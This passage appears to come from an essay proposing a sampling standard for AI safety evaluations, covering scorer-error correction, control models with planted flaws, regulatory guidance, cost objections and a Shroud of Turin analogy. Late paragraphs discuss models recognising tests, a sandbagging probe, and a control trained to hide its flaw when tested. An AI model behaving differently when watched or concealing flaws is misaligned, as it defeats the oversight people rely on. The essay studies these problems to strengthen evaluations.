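where d is the share of harmful replies that the scorer catches and f is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags. Suppose people have carefully labelled a set of replies from the control models, and on these the scorer catches 75% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. If the measured rate for the real model is 5%, the true rate is (5 − 2)/(75 − 2), or about 4.1%. If the measured rate is 2%, false alarms could account for all of it.

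This correction works only if the scorer makes the same kinds of mistakes on the real model as on the controls. It may not, because models differ in how they refuse and in what they write when confused. A control built from the model under test therefore has an advantage over an unrelated model.

Developers can plant only the flaws they think of, and these may be easier to find than flaws that arise by accident during training. A high detection rate on the controls is therefore encouraging but less conclusive than a low one, because it may overstate how well the evaluators would find unexpected problems.

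### Existing guidance

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 and invited comments until 31 March. The International Network based much of its July guide on that draft and still linked to the January version. On 24 November, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) opened another draft for comment until 22 February. Uplift studies measure how much a system improves people's ability to carry out a task, which is a different problem from estimating how often a model misbehaves.

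The European Union's guidance is in the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), where GPAI stands for general-purpose AI. Its safety chapter covers models that pose what the EU calls systemic risk. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that companies may follow the code or show in other ways that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and that the European Commission was due to start enforcing the Act's rules for such models on 2 August 2026.

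The code requires companies to draw out a model's abilities with methods that match both the resources of potential misusers and the model's expected use, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025). It also requires independent evaluators to assess the model, according to the institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), unless the model is demonstrably as safe as an existing one or the company can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts.

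| Guidance | Status | Main provisions related to sampling | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's playbook | Company advice, May 2026 | State the claim, task content, tested system, budget, elicitation methods and validity checks | Leaves open how to test tendencies to misbehave |
| NIST AI 800-2 | Voluntary draft, January 2026 | Define objectives, choose benchmarks that meet them, and analyse and report the results | Covers automated benchmarks, mainly of capabilities |
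| International Network's guide | Voluntary, July 2026 | State exclusions, separate tuning from final items, record settings and keep full logs | Excludes tests of safeguards and of tendencies to misbehave |
| *Code of Practice for GPAI* | Voluntary way to comply with EU law, July 2025 | Valid and reproducible evaluations, realistic elicitation and independent evaluators | Safety chapter covers only models with systemic risk |
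| Singh and colleagues | Recommendations to Chatbot Arena, 2025 | Publish all scores, limit private versions, show models to voters fairly, and remove models equally and openly | Concern one public ranking |

The guidance covers capabilities in the most detail and has much less on how often a model will misbehave in ordinary use, which many safety claims depend on. Princeton University researchers noticed a related gap in NIST's draft and urged the agency to make reliability a separate objective alongside accuracy. The EU code goes further in one respect by requiring evidence that test results hold in real conditions. METR's template for companies that follow the code also has a section on monitoring models after release.

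The proposed standard makes three main additions to both OpenAI's playbook and the International Network's guide: control models with planted flaws, strata shared between evaluators, and a comparison of forecasts with later use.

### Objections to the standard

Cost is a serious problem for long tasks. If a short chat costs two cents to run and score, the 6,000 runs in the three-evaluator design cost $120. If an agent task costs $50, the same number of runs costs $300,000, not including the cost of building a control model. A large company can afford this, but many university groups can't. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that resource-intensive evaluations may increase inequality among researchers, and the International Network leaves open which practices evaluators with small budgets should prioritize.

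Every safety evaluation should at least state the claim, the exclusions, the configuration and the number of variants, which takes almost no effort. Using several evaluators and purpose-built controls is worth the extra work when a release depends on the result. To avoid long delays, the evaluators can agree on the strata, write the prompts and practise on the controls while the developer is still training the model, so that only the final runs have to wait for the finished version.

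Publishing item-level results could reveal the test questions, which would contaminate the next evaluation and might help attackers. Evaluators can reduce this risk by publishing only a code number, stratum and result for each item, and showing the full text to a few outside reviewers. They could also publish a random subset of the questions after each round and replace them with new ones. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a government programme that grades models on data reserved for the purpose. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* reports that the programme will start with models that interpret images. Secret questions still need outside review, because undetected faults could mislead people for years. OpenAI found the faults in SWE-bench Verified by having engineers read the problems.

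Privacy limits which conversations evaluators can use. A developer could run the evaluators' software on its own computers and release only the totals, so that no outsider reads a private chat. The developer should still leave out users who have refused to let it use their data, which may bias the sample. To gauge this bias, it could compare the included and excluded groups on permitted information such as language or conversation length, much as the Dutch statisticians used official registers to check who had answered their survey. If the groups differ, the developer can reweight the sample, though this corrects only for the features it compared.

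When a model has a new ability, there may be no past conversations to sample. A staged release can help, in which the developer gives the new version to a small group of randomly chosen users, samples their conversations and expands access if the results are good. Random choice matters because volunteers may use the new ability differently from everyone else. To show that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, evaluators would need to check about 30,000 independent conversations and find no failures, by the rule of three. This approach is unsuitable when even one failure would be unacceptably harmful. Developers have to look for those failures by attacking the model before release.

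Yu and colleagues also suggest allowing for unknown uses with a safety margin, as engineers do for bridges. A developer might multiply the measured failure rate by five to allow for situations the test did not cover. If the test found no failures, the developer has to multiply the upper confidence limit instead, because five times zero is zero. After 3,000 trials without a failure, the limit is 0.1%, and the margin would raise it to 0.5%. Developers will have to use their judgement to choose the margin until they have compared many forecasts with real use.

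The most serious objection is that a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. To see whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately do badly, Apollo Research told it that high scores could lead its developer to block its release or remove some of its abilities. It still answered correctly, but OpenAI reports that 52% of the samples showed moderate or stronger signs that the model knew it was in an alignment test. The figure was zero in comparison samples without that incentive. A larger random sample or a second evaluator would not remove this uncertainty.

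Sampling from real conversations makes a test harder for a model to recognise, and comparing forecasts with later use can reveal that the model behaves differently after release. The standard could also include an especially difficult control: a model trained to hide its flaw whenever it suspects it is being tested. If evaluators couldn't catch this control, they should not treat good behaviour in their tests as strong evidence about a model that often suspects it is being tested. Catching the control would be encouraging, but it would not prove that they could catch a more capable model that had learned to hide a flaw by itself.

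### Where the analogy fails

A language model has no single failure rate. It may really fail on 3% of health questions and 11% of agent tasks, so a difference between strata need not mean that anything went wrong with the test. Dating the Shroud of Turin is different because its linen, if it is all original, has only one age. A large difference between samples from six sites would therefore suggest a repair, contamination or a laboratory error.

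Models and people can react to a safety evaluation, whereas a cloth's age stays the same whether or not anyone tests it or publishes the result. A model may recognise a test, its developer may train it on the published questions, and attackers may change their methods after reading the report. Random sampling protects against accidental patterns in the material, but it cannot by itself prevent these reactions from making the results misleading. An AI standard therefore needs fresh prompts and repeated checks even if its original sampling was excellent.

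In other ways, AI evaluators have an easier task than archaeologists. Developers can copy a model and give the copy a flaw of their choice, but nobody can make a second Shroud with a known age and the same history. Developers can also compare their forecasts with millions of real conversations soon after release, whereas no later event will reveal the true age of the cloth.
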